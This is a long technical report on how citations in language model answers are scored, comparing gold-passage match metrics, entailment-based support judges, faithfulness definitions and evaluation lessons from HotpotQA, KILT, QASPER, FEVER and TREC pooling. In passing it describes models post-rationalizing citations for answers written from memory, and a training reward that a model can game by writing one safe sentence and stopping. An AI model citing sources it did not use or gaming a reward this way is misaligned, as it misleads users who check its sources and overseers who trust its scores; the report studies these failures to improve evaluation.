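# Scoring citations in language model answers: gold passages, overlap metrics and tests of support

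## What a citation score measures

Citation scoring measures how well the references in a language model's answer lead back to evidence for what the answer states. Many systems give the model documents to answer from and have it attach a reference to each statement. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers, turn those references into a number. One common rule compares the passages the model cited with a list of correct passages that annotators drew up beforehand. Under that rule, a citation to any passage off the list counts as wrong, even if the passage states the same fact. Other rules count different things, so the same answer can score well under one and badly under another. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found 300 distinct metrics, but only two evaluation frameworks that more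 than one paper used.

### From question to cited answer

Most systems that cite their sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component uses the user's question to find passages in a collection. The system labels these passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with a marker after each sentence that names the passage or passages it is based on. Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages that fit. Schreieder and colleagues report that, among approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% search first and 18% write first.

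Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, describes a commercial version. The software splits each document into chunks, usually single sentences, and a citation can point to one chunk or several consecutive ones. The answer is returned in blocks of text, each of which can contain a claim and a list of citations with their locations (page ranges for PDFs, character ranges for plain text). Developers who want different chunks can divide the documents themselves. The choice of chunks affects scoring because it affects whether two citations point to "the same passage".

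Anthropic wants citations so that developers can verify answers and show sources to their users. Both uses depend on the cited passage supporting the claim. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested how often this holds for the summaries that Google shows above its search results. They sent Google 55,393 trending queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got 7,583 summaries back. A language model then split the summaries into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1% of all claims, the cited text contradicted the claim or gave conflicting evidence, and for another 7.0%, the text the researchers could collect did not address the claim. The 7.0% may be slightly high because their crawler skipped social media and saw only the open part of paywalled pages.

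Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source and its agreement with the claim were largely independent, so a developer cannot fix bad citations just by restricting the search to reputable publishers. Someone has to compare claims with passages, but nobody can read 98,020 claims every time a developer changes the prompt, the search component or the model. Developers therefore want a score that shows whether the citations got better or worse.

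### An example

Suppose a user asks how a fictional company's net income, its profit after all costs and taxes, changed between 2024 and 2025. The search component returns five passages, and the benchmark's annotators have marked two of them as the evidence.

| Passage | In the annotators' list? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | The 2025 income statement, giving net income of $12 million |
| P2 | Yes | The 2024 report, giving net income of $9 million |
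| P3 | No | A chairman's letter that restates the 2025 net income |
| P4 | No | A passage giving 2025 operating income of $12 million |
| P5 | No | A passage about staffing |

Three models write the same true sentence: "Net income rose from $9 million in 2024 to $12 million in 2025." Answer A cites P2 and P3, answer B cites P2 and P4, and answer C cites P1, P2 and P3. A test of correctness would score all three the same, so any difference in their scores has to come from the citations.

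The sentence depends on two *fact units*, the 2024 figure and the 2025 figure. The term comes from *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated evidence in long illustrated documents, and means one atomic fact that a reader needs to reach the answer. A simple lookup has one unit, and a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. Some questions have no units that anyone could locate. For example, the evidence for how many line plots a report contains is the whole report. Yuan and colleagues leave such questions out.

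### Match, support and use

P1 and P2 are the *gold passages*, the passages that count as evidence for the answer, either because annotators marked them or because of how the benchmark was built. Benchmarks differ in where their gold comes from. *MCITEBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 3,000 questions on academic papers, many of them taken from peer review. When a paper's authors had answered a reviewer by pointing to a table or section, annotators found it and recorded it as gold. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) turned the titles and abstracts of 63 machine learning papers into research questions and used each paper's reference list as the gold set, which averaged 17.7 papers.

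Scoring by match then needs only two sets, the cited passages *C* and the gold passages *G*. *Precision* is the share of the cited passages that are gold, and *recall* is the share of the gold passages that the answer cites:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

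If a model cites four passages, and two of them are among the five gold passages, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to whichever is lower. A model that cites twenty passages, including the only gold one, has perfect recall but a precision of 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.53, but F1 is below 0.10.

These formulas don't use the text of the answer. Two models that both cited P1 and P2 would get the same match score even if one wrote that net income had fallen and the other that it had risen.

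A passage *supports* a claim when, read alone or with the other passages cited for the claim, it establishes the claim. Support is usually defined more precisely as entailment. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), on a benchmark for sustainable finance, defines a citation as correct if the cited document was among those retrieved and entails the statement. A passage can closely resemble a claim without entailing it. P4 shares a company, a year, a dollar figure and the word "income" with the claim but entails no part of it, because operating income is profit before interest and taxes.

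A *support judge* decides whether a citation supports a claim. The judge can be a person, a prompted language model, or an entailment model, which is a classifier trained to decide whether a premise establishes a hypothesis. An entailment model outputs a probability, so the researcher must also choose a cut-off. Chaganti counts a claim as supported at 0.5 or above.

Human judges often grade instead. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology mark systems for the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes their scale. A sentence earns a weight of 1 for full support, if the cited segment supports all of its information, 0.5 for partial support, if the segment supports some of it, and 0 for no support. The assessors read only the first document that each sentence cites. A sentence like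 the one about net income, whose two figures are in two documents, can therefore earn partial support at best, however well the model cites. For this reason, the definition of support used here includes the words "or with the other passages cited for it".

A model's citations can match fewer of the gold papers and still support its claims equally well, as Chaganti's experiment shows. A model small enough to run on a laptop wrote cited briefs on the 63 questions, working from either the gold papers or whatever the search component had found. With 1,500 characters of each source shown, the cited sources supported 58% of the cited claims in both conditions, although recall of the gold papers was 0.60 with the gold papers supplied and 0.40 with search results. With only 400 characters shown, support was higher with search results, at 0.45 against 0.37. Chaganti describes the result as an agent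 that can support its claims while citing the wrong sources. "Wrong" is a strong word, though, because a reference list records the papers that one team chose to cite, and a different paper on the same point may have served as well.

A passage is *used* when it causes what the model writes. If the company in the example is famous, both figures may have been in the model's training data. The model could then write the sentence from memory and cite P3 because P3 agrees with it, which researchers call post-rationalization. The answer would look the same as one drawn from P3, so checking whether P3 supports the sentence or is on the gold list would not reveal the difference. To detect use, a researcher has to look inside the model or change its input and see what happens to the answer.

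A model can also use a passage but garble it, so that the passage doesn't support the resulting sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) list this as a separate case, in which the model cites context that it used but that does not contain the statement.

### Terms with more than one meaning

Researchers have not settled on names for match, support and use. "Faithfulness" is the most confusing term, because some researchers mean support by it and others mean use.

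Chaganti's "cited claim faithfulness" is a support score, the share of cited claims that the cited source entails. Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, also has a support score, called faithfulness. According to *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025), Ragas lists the claims in an answer, checks whether each follows from the retrieved context (everything the search component returned), and divides the number that do by the total. Because Ragas doesn't check claims against the specific passages cited, an answer can get a perfect faithfulness score even if every citation marker points to the wrong passage.

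By contrast, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call a citation unfaithful if it names a source the model did not use. Wallat and colleagues noticed that "faithful" was being used in two senses and proposed a single definition. They call a citation faithful if the document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* adopts the same conditions under the names existence, support and causality.

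A support score compares an answer with the text it cites, so treating it as a measure of how much the model used its sources can lead to wrong conclusions. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) evaluates systems for scientific question answering and reports a Ragas-based "Citation Faithfulness" of 0.758 for the team's own pipeline and 0.417 for GPT-5.5. The team takes the lower score as a sign of "low reliance on cited contexts", but GPT-5.5 may have either ignored its sources or read them and added claims they don't support.

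From here on, this report uses *citation faithfulness* only in the stricter sense of Wallat and colleagues, which requires that the passage supports the claim and causally influenced the model's statement of it. It uses *support* for scores that measure only whether the passage supports the claim, whatever they are called in their own papers.

"Citation F1" is similarly ambiguous, and Hu and colleagues report both versions. Their Citation F1 is a support score. A judge model, GPT-4o, grades how far the cited evidence supports each sentence (0, 0.5 or 1), which gives recall, and marks whether each cited item is relevant to the sentence, which gives precision. Their Source F1 is a match score, which pools the citations of the whole answer and compares them with the gold evidence using the formulas above. Schreieder and colleagues found the same two families of metrics across the field. One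 tests support with an entailment model, the other compares citations with a gold standard, and both include precision, recall and F1.

The two scores can differ widely. On explanation questions with a single gold source, GPT-4o scored 84.24 on Citation F1 and 56.82 on Source F1. Hu and colleagues conclude that even strong models struggle to cite the evidence that bears directly on the question. Another possible explanation is that these questions call for long answers, and some of the statements in a long answer may rest on other parts of the paper. With one gold item, each further passage the model cites lowers precision, even if it supports the sentence it follows. The published averages do not show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

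Source F1 can also be the higher of the two scores. On questions that ask the model to locate one fact, Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 68.86 on Source F1 and 58.75 on Citation F1. It found the gold source more reliably than it wrote sentences its citations supported. No fixed correction therefore converts one score into the other, and "citation F1" in a results table means little unless the reader knows which score was computed. From here on, *gold citation F1* means the comparison with gold passages.

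Researchers use "attribution" even more loosely. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, found that researchers use "attribution metric" both for scores that track whether a passage is on the right topic or from the right place and for scores that track whether it supports a statement.

### Citations outside the gold set

Citations to P3 and P4 are both *non-gold citations*, and both look plausible at a glance. But a reader can use P3 to check the 2025 figure, while P4 would mislead them. Different kinds of plausible non-gold passages therefore need different treatment.

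A *copy* is a non-gold passage that by itself states the same fact as the gold passage. P3 is a copy of P1 for the 2025 figure. Neither passage gives the 2024 figure, so neither supports the whole sentence about the rise. Whether a passage is a copy therefore depends on the fact unit, and each unit has to be checked separately. Copies can arise when summaries repeat key findings, prose restates charts, or financial filings give the same figure in several statements. Yuan and colleagues call a copy strict when it gives the same entity and the same value, so "fully 92%" is a strict copy of "92%". A pointer such as "see page 16" does not count as a copy.

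*Partial supporters* contribute something to the claim without establishing a full fact unit. Some are vague. If the company's website announced that net income had grown by about a third, that would support the rise but neither dollar figure; Yuan and colleagues would call it a loose copy. Others are pieces of a calculation. The net income of $12 million can be calculated only by combining a passage giving 2025 revenue of $80 million with another giving total costs, taxes included, of $68 million. Marking a partial supporter as plainly wrong would be harsh. How much credit it deserves depends on what the model cites next to it and on how exact the claim is.

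A *distractor* resembles the evidence in topic, wording or numbers but does not support the claim, as P4 does. Of the plausible non-gold citations, only those to distractors are plain errors. (Citing P5, which is about staffing, would also be an error, but not a plausible one.) Distractors matter to scoring because the scorer, like the model, can mistake them for evidence. Ding and colleagues took sentences from reference answers to ambiguous questions and mixed each sentence's own passages with five passages from other questions, chosen for high word overlap. When they ranked the passages by word overlap alone, a distractor ranked above all of the sentence's own passages 22.5% of the time. Ranking by similarity in meaning reduced this to 6.6%. The test labels passages by where they came from, without human judgment of support, and its distractors come from other questions, while P4 is about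 the right company and year and gives the right number.

The label "distractor" in a benchmark is not always reliable, either. Hu and colleagues add randomly chosen items from the same paper to each question's evidence and label them all distractors. But the same information can appear in a paper's abstract, its conclusion, and sentences that restate a table, and random selection alone does not exclude these repetitions. Some of the items that count against a model under Source F1 may therefore repeat the correct evidence.

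## The case for scoring citations against gold passages

A gold passage is one that somebody judged to be evidence for an answer before any model answered the question. After that, scoring citations only requires calculating precision and recall. Two researchers who apply the same formula to the same outputs get the same number, and neither has to pay for a judge model or worry that its provider has updated it. The labels also stay usable for years. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, published 112,779 questions about Wikipedia along with the sentences that answer them. Eight years later, Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, used those labels to score a new system's citations on all 7,405 validation questions. They left a second measurement, which tests whether removing a document changes the answer, out of that evaluation because it takes about eleven model runs per question.

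A judge that reads claims and passages can also be wrong, especially when the evidence is complicated. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) points to earlier work in which the accuracy of automatic judges fell to about 50% on complex cases, and it introduces a benchmark with known evidence to avoid such judges. In the paper's example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document has left out half of the evidence. A judge model might miss this omission if it has already learned from its training data that Kinshasa is the capital. Scoring against a gold list that contains both documents gives a recall of 0.5 without relying on a judge.

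Citing a distractor loses points just as mechanically. In the net income example, a judge who overlooks the word "operating" could accept P4 as support, but P4 isn't on the gold list, so citing it lowers precision. The list can also record which source the annotators wanted. If they deliberately chose the income statement over the chairman's letter, a model that cites the letter has failed to find the intended source, and a benchmark of search skill may reasonably penalize that.

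### Three benchmarks and their annotators

Yang and colleagues wanted question-answering systems to show the evidence for their answers. They gave crowd workers two related Wikipedia paragraphs, asked for a question that needs both, and had the workers mark the sentences that determine the answer, which they call supporting facts. In one version of the test, the system receives the two gold paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors that a word-matching search returned for the question. It has to produce the answer and the supporting facts. The scorer computes F1 on the set of sentences and also a joint F1, which multiplies the precision and recall of the answer (*ans*) by those of the supporting facts (*sup*):

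$$P^{\text{joint}} = P^{\text{ans}} P^{\text{sup}}, \qquad R^{\text{joint}} = R^{\text{ans}} R^{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_1^{\text{joint}} = \frac{2 P^{\text{joint}} R^{\text{joint}}}{P^{\text{joint}} + R^{\text{joint}}}$$

A system needs both a good answer and good evidence to score well on the joint measure. The 2018 baseline model scored 58.99 on answers, 66.62 on supporting facts and 41.37 on the joint measure.

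The gold set is a single worker's choice, and it can include more sentences than the answer needs. One question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five sentences. Three are enough: one names Malfunkshun and its only album, one says that its lead singer Andrew Wood was later in Mother Love Bone, and one says that Wood died days before "Apple" was due. A system that cited only those three would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75.

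To estimate human performance, Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions, then compared the original worker's response with the new response that matched it best. Workers agreed less on supporting facts than on answers, perhaps because choosing the facts is more subjective. The scorer compares a system's response only with the original worker's, so the system can't benefit from the best of several matches.

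*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) allows for more than one valid source. It maps eleven datasets to a single snapshot of Wikipedia and scores evidence by page. An answer can have several *provenance sets*, each a complete group of pages. For a set of *R* pages, R-precision is *r*/*R*, where *r* is the number of those pages that appear among the system's top *R* pages. If an answer has several sets, KILT uses the highest R-precision among them. Its combined scores give credit for an answer only if R-precision is 1.

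Counting an answer only when the right page also ranks first is a strict rule. One early retrieval-augmented model got 44.39% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, exactly right, but its score fell to 32.69% under this rule. On HotpotQA, where two pages have to rank first, it fell from 26.97% to 3.21%.

Natural Questions originally had one gold page per question. Petroni and colleagues suspected that other pages would do as well, so they paid crowd workers to read four passages that search systems had found for each question. They added a passage if at least two of three workers thought it contained enough evidence. The average rose from 1 to 1.57 pages per question. The workers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.3, and it was 0.1 for ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations. Petroni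 and colleagues still warn that their lists may be incomplete because so much information is repeated across Wikipedia.

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021) introduced QASPER, a benchmark of questions about papers on language technology, and the name Evidence F1. In the test set, 98% of questions have references from more than one annotator. The scorer compares a prediction with each reference and keeps the highest F1, so a system has to agree with only one annotator. If one annotator marked only paragraph *a* and another marked only paragraph *b*, a system that cites either paragraph alone gets 1, but a system that cites both gets 0.67.

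Estimated human performance on Evidence F1 is 71.6, so a system that scores in the low seventies agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports that 43.9% of the QASPER questions it used have several evidence paragraphs, so finding one good paragraph is often not enough.

Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, limited Evidence F1 to tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, such as deciding whether a contract implies a statement. They found it "too rigid" for free-form answers, including those in QASPER, because a model may give a different answer from the reference and cite the right evidence for it. This limit is sensible because gold scoring works best when every correct answer has to rely on the same passages.

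### Titles and text spans

For documents and passages, gold citation F1 compares identifiers. Other versions compare titles or the quoted words themselves, which allows inexact matches.

Faizan and Alharthi compare titles by Jaccard similarity, the number of words two titles share divided by the number of different words in both. A cited title *t* counts as correct if its similarity to some gold title *g* reaches a threshold τ. With *C* for the set of cited titles, *G* for the set of gold titles and *s* for similarity:

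$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{t \in C : s(t,g) \ge \tau \text{ for some } g \in G\}|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{g \in G : s(t,g) \ge \tau \text{ for some } t \in C\}|}{|G|}$$

F1 combines precision and recall. Faizan and Alharthi set the similarity threshold τ at 0.34, which is low enough to create false matches. For example, "Ed Wood", the film director, and "Ed Wood (film)" are separate Wikipedia pages, but their titles have a similarity of 0.67. On HotpotQA, average F1 was 0.7155 whether they used this threshold or exact matching. The model cites numbered labels instead of typing out titles, so there were probably few inexact titles for a looser rule to match.

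The same system answered only 53.53% of the questions correctly, so it often found the right pages and still got the answer wrong. Its limit of two cited documents also helped it, because every HotpotQA question has exactly two gold paragraphs.

Scoring text spans is harder because two people rarely mark exactly the same words. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had models follow each claim with a document label and a word-for-word quotation. Their system is called FullCite. They scored the labels by document F1 and compared the quotations with gold spans using three measures of overlap:

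- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both spans in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the sequence has *L* words and the spans have *m* and *n*, the balanced score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).
- Token Jaccard is the same ratio as for titles, applied to the words of the two spans.
- chrF++ compares short runs of characters and words. From their precision *P* and recall *R* it computes (1 + β²)*PR*/(β²*P* + *R*), where β is usually 2, which gives recall more weight.

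Partial credit for overlap helps when a model quotes the right sentence but starts a few words late. When the model quotes a different sentence, partial credit can favor the wrong passage, because overlap metrics measure shared wording. Suppose the gold span in P1 reads "Net income was $12 million in 2025". P3 states the same fact as "In 2025 the company earned a profit after tax of $12 million", and the distractor P4 reads "Operating income was $12 million in 2025". P4 scores 0.86 on ROUGE-L and 0.75 on Jaccard, while P3 scores 0.21 and 0.27.

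Yeginbergen and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate from 1 to 5 how well each quotation supported its claim. The table gives the gold scores for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on general questions (ASQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from many professional fields (ExpertQA). The first number in each cell is document F1, and the second is the score for quoted spans.

| How the model cites | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
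|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 18.16 / 12.42 | 36.57 / 28.84 | 42.15 / 16.01 |
| Software forces exact quotation | 39.43 / 29.99 | 38.91 / 20.76 | 56.06 / 27.34 |
| Software repairs quotations afterwards | 53.17 / 41.80 | 43.37 / 20.90 | 44.18 / 30.13 |

Average support ratings were high for every method, and highest when software repaired the quotations. But even those outputs matched the gold spans poorly, scoring between 20.90 and 41.80.

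The number of documents the models cite may explain part of the gap in the document scores. BioASQ questions come with five documents, and about four-fifths of the citations point to the first two. If all five are gold, an answer that cites two of them can score at most 0.57, even if both fully support it. Support ratings are also flawed, because a model can quote an irrelevant sentence, restate it as a claim and earn full support. That citation would be marked wrong in a comparison with gold passages.

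ASQA and ExpertQA name only the source documents, so Yeginbergen and colleagues used a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, to pick out the evidence spans that serve as gold passages. They then reviewed the spans by hand and dropped about 850 examples, many of which had only background information in their documents. Scoring against gold passages still needs judgment, but people can check that judgment once and reuse it for every model.

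### Separating wrong answers from missing citations

A low gold score can mean that a model cited badly or that it misunderstood the question and cited evidence for something else. Buchmann and Gurevych separate the two with *filtered recall@k*. It averages recall over the set *Q<sup>f</sup>* of questions that the model answered correctly, and for each question *i* it counts only the first *k<sub>i</sub>* citations:

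$$R^f@k = \frac{1}{|Q^f|} \sum_{i \in Q^f} \frac{|C_i^{(k_i)} \cap G_i|}{|G_i|}, \qquad k_i = |G_i| + 1$$

The citation score includes only correct answers, which are those that score above 0.7 against the reference answer. Without this filter, wrong answers would lower the citation score even though no document could have supported them. The effect is large on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps of reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has a citation recall of 62.5 on all questions and 76.1 on those it answered correctly.

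The limit on citations stops a model from raising its recall by citing all of the roughly twenty documents that come with each question. The limit is one more than the number of gold documents, so a model can add one extra citation without penalty.

The filter leaves each model with a different set of questions, which makes filtered scores harder to compare. The smallest Qwen3 model answered only 1.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, about 27 in all, and has a filtered recall of 50.0. The next size up answered 29.7% correctly but has a filtered recall of 40.9. On all questions, the larger model has slightly higher recall, at 31.8 against 30.5. The smallest model may have got only the easiest questions right, so filtered scores are best read alongside the share of correct answers.

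All but the smallest of the 18 models had nearly perfect recall on questions with one gold document, but recall was lower on questions that need several. GPT-5.2, the best of them, reached only 87.0 on MuSiQue. When it missed evidence, it cited one document too few on average. A judge who checked only the citations the model gave would not have found these omissions.

Buchmann and Gurevych could trust their gold passages because they controlled most of what the other documents contained. For RepliQA, they picked one paragraph containing the answer as gold and drew the distractors from paragraphs without it. For NeoQA, a set of invented news stories, they chose distractors from the same story that lacked the relevant facts. They had no such control over QASPER and government reports, so they called the evidence labels there incomplete and switched to entailment models.

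### Gold passages as a training reward

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model tries, so a formula that takes little compute is attractive. Yang and colleagues used HotpotQA's labels for training from the start, teaching their baseline to predict the supporting facts along with the answer, which raised its answer F1 from 56.19 to 58.28.

Leaving citations out of the training signal can make them worse. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a method for improving a language model's instructions. The first version learned only from how answers were reached, and on HotpotQA its answer F1 rose but its supporting-fact F1 fell. The revised version had to learn about supporting facts as well.

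Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, made a gold score part of the training reward. Each sentence in their reference answers comes with one or more triples that give a document, a sentence in it, and how the answer uses that sentence (quotation, compression or inference). They first trained Qwen3-8B, another open Alibaba model, to imitate the reference answers, then had it write several answers to each question and made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

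Half of the reward scheme compares the wording of each generated sentence with the closest reference sentence. The other half scores the triples. For each of the *M* reference sentences, a program finds the generated sentence *j*(*k*) closest in meaning to reference sentence *k* and computes the F1 of the two sets of triples, or gives zero if the sentences are not similar enough:

$$R_{\text{prov}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left(\text{sim}(k, j(k)) \ge 0.5\right) \times F1_k$$

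The trained model reached a provenance F1 of 51.21, compared with 44.55 for the best of 14 other models and 32.53 for Qwen3-8B before training. Wei and colleagues then removed parts of the training one at a time. BLEU measures the overlap in wording between an answer and the reference. The last column is a judge model's overall rating out of 5.

| Training | Provenance F1 | BLEU | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
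| Full method | 51.21 | 42.22 | 3.14 |
| No provenance reward | 24.67 | 11.94 | 2.20 |
| No wording reward | 60.32 | 24.60 | 2.71 |
| Imitation only | 50.48 | 41.82 | 2.62 |

Most of the improvement in citations came from imitation learning. Reinforcement learning with both rewards added less than a point of F1, although it raised the judge's rating by about half a point. Rewarding only the triples produced the highest F1 but much worse answers, so training on gold F1 alone can improve the citation score while making the product worse.

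Using the wording reward alone did even more damage and made the wording itself worse. This may be because the reward averages over the sentences the model writes, so a model can score well by writing one safe sentence and stopping. The provenance reward averages over the reference sentences, so it penalizes omissions.

Scores depend heavily on how finely the scorer divides the text. When Wei and colleagues ignored sentences and relations and compared only documents, GenProve's F1 rose to 92.43. This is lower than both its average precision (94.45) and its average recall (93.16), which is possible only if F1 was calculated for each answer and then averaged. The rival systems' F1 scores in the same comparison equal, or nearly equal, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Calculated that way, GenProve's F1 would be 93.80. The difference is small, but the table evidently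 uses two definitions of "document F1".

Experts checked that the marked sentences fully support each reference answer, but other sentences might also fully support it. If a document says the same thing twice, this reward teaches the model to cite the sentence that the annotators happened to mark.

### One annotated home for each fact

In the net income example, the gold set is P1 and P2. Answer A cites P2 and P3, so one of its two citations is gold and it cites one of the two gold passages. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Answer B cites P2 and P4 and has the same scores. Answer C cites P1, P2 and P3, which gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8.

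| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold citation F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Filtered recall, first three citations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Credit only if the top two are the gold pair | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B tie under every rule in the table because neither P3 nor P4 is on the list, even though A's citations fully support the sentence and B's do not. C also loses some F1 for citing P3, although P3 is accurate and relevant.

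The tie depends on the assumption that the annotated source for each fact is the only correct one, so a citation to any other source is a mistake. Faizan and Alharthi make this assumption when they call a title match "necessary but not sufficient" for a faithful citation, because a match is necessary only if no other page supports the fact. KILT's scoring can relax the assumption, but annotators would first have to find P3. If they then listed P2 and P3 as a second complete set, A would get full marks and B would stay at 0.5 on F1.

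Benchmarks mostly serve to compare systems, and scoring against a fixed list of gold passages can still rank systems correctly if the bias affects them all equally. Suppose 90% of system X's citations are valid, including those to copies of gold passages, and 80% of system Y's are. If three-quarters of each system's valid citations are to gold passages, the measured precision is 0.675 for X and 0.60 for Y. Both numbers are too low, but X still ranks higher.

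The reply fails if the systems differ in which copy of a fact they tend to cite. If Y tends to cite the financial tables that the annotators also preferred, 90% of its valid citations might land on gold passages. Its measured precision would then be 0.72, higher than X's, even though its true precision is lower. How often this happens on real benchmarks has to be measured. The risk is probably smallest when a developer compares two versions of one system that differ only in how they phrase answers. It is larger when the developer changes the search component or how documents are split, since either change can shift citations from one copy of a fact to another.

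## The case for listing every passage that states the fact

A gold list with one passage per fact can rank systems wrongly if they tend to cite different copies of the fact. One remedy is to keep comparing citations with the list but make the list longer. In the net income example, citing P3 counts as an error only because the annotators stopped at P1. If the list contained both, the formulas for precision and recall could count either as correct. The KILT team partly did this by paying crowd workers to add Wikipedia pages. Researchers in fact-checking and search evaluation have gone further, and their experience shows what a longer list can fix and how hard it is to complete one.

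### Evidence sets in FEVER

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 185,445 short claims to check against Wikipedia. Annotators labeled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that settle the claim. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it takes two sentences from two pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one stating that this county is the most populous. Together they form an evidence set, a minimal group of sentences that fully supports or refutes the claim.

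A claim can have several evidence sets *E<sub>i</sub>*. The main measure, the FEVER score, gives credit if the system's label is right and its cited sentences *C* contain at least one complete set (*E<sub>i</sub>* ⊆ *C* for some *i*). A partial set gets no credit. In the net income example, the sets would be {P1, P2} and {P2, P3}, so answers A and C would pass and answer B would fail.

The FEVER score does not penalize extra citations. In a 2018 competition on the benchmark, the second-placed team scored 62.52% although only 22.16% of the sentences it cited were in the gold evidence. The organizers therefore also reported precision, which penalizes a system for citing evidence that the annotators missed.

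Thorne and colleagues measured how much evidence their annotators had missed. They gave 1% of the data to expert annotators, who could search all of Wikipedia for as long as they liked. The ordinary annotators, whose instructions suggested two to three minutes per claim, had found 72.36% of the evidence that the experts found. Many of the gaps were trivial. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. But gaps also affected how systems were scored. When they examined 961 of their own system's apparent failures, they found valid new evidence in 21.85%. They recommended that people check such "false positives" before anyone relies on the scores.

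The organizers of the competition took this advice, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*. After the competition closed, volunteers from the 23 teams and three organizers read evidence that the systems had submitted. They drew on 18,846 claims that at least one system had got wrong, favoring claims that many systems had missed and evidence from the better systems. By publication, they had checked 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets, 280 of them single sentences. They also found 87 claims labeled "impossible to settle" that could be settled using Wikipedia. These numbers can't be projected onto the whole test set, because the volunteers looked where omissions were likely. But they had reached only about 3% of the 18,846 claims, so many omissions probably remained.

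### Unjudged documents in search evaluation

Search researchers have faced incomplete lists for much longer. Their test collections consist of documents, search topics and judgments of which documents are relevant to which topic. In the early Cranfield experiments, people judged all 1,400 documents for each of 225 topics. Modern collections are too large for this, so TREC uses *pooling*. Assessors combine the top results of many systems, judge those documents, and treat everything else as irrelevant.

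A system that did not contribute to the pool can lose points for finding relevant documents that assessors have not judged. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, call pooling inherently biased against such systems. *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023) gives an example from a collection of COVID-19 research. Assessors had not judged 22.4% of one neural search system's top-ten results. Once people judged them, the system's nDCG@10 score, which gives more weight to relevant results near the top, rose from 0.652 to 0.735.

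Skipping the unjudged documents is a cheaper solution. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called *bpref* that uses only judged documents. For a topic with *m* relevant documents, it is

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{r} \left(1 - \frac{n_r}{m}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the relevant documents *r* that the system retrieved, and *n<sub>r</sub>* is how many of the first *m* documents judged irrelevant rank above *r*. Adding unjudged documents to the results cannot change the score.

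Buckley and Voorhees tested a slightly modified bpref by deleting judgments at random and ranking the same systems again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. In the noisiest of three collections, tau stayed above 0.9 until they had deleted half of the judgments. They were less sure about new kinds of system. A good system that finds documents for unusual reasons might retrieve more irrelevant documents that nobody has judged, and bpref would not count them.

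Skipping unjudged passages would not break the tie between answers A and B. Suppose the annotators read only P1 and P2. Each answer then has one judged citation, P2, so both have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Copies and distractors are scored the same way until somebody reads them. Models could also add unjudged citations without lowering their scores.

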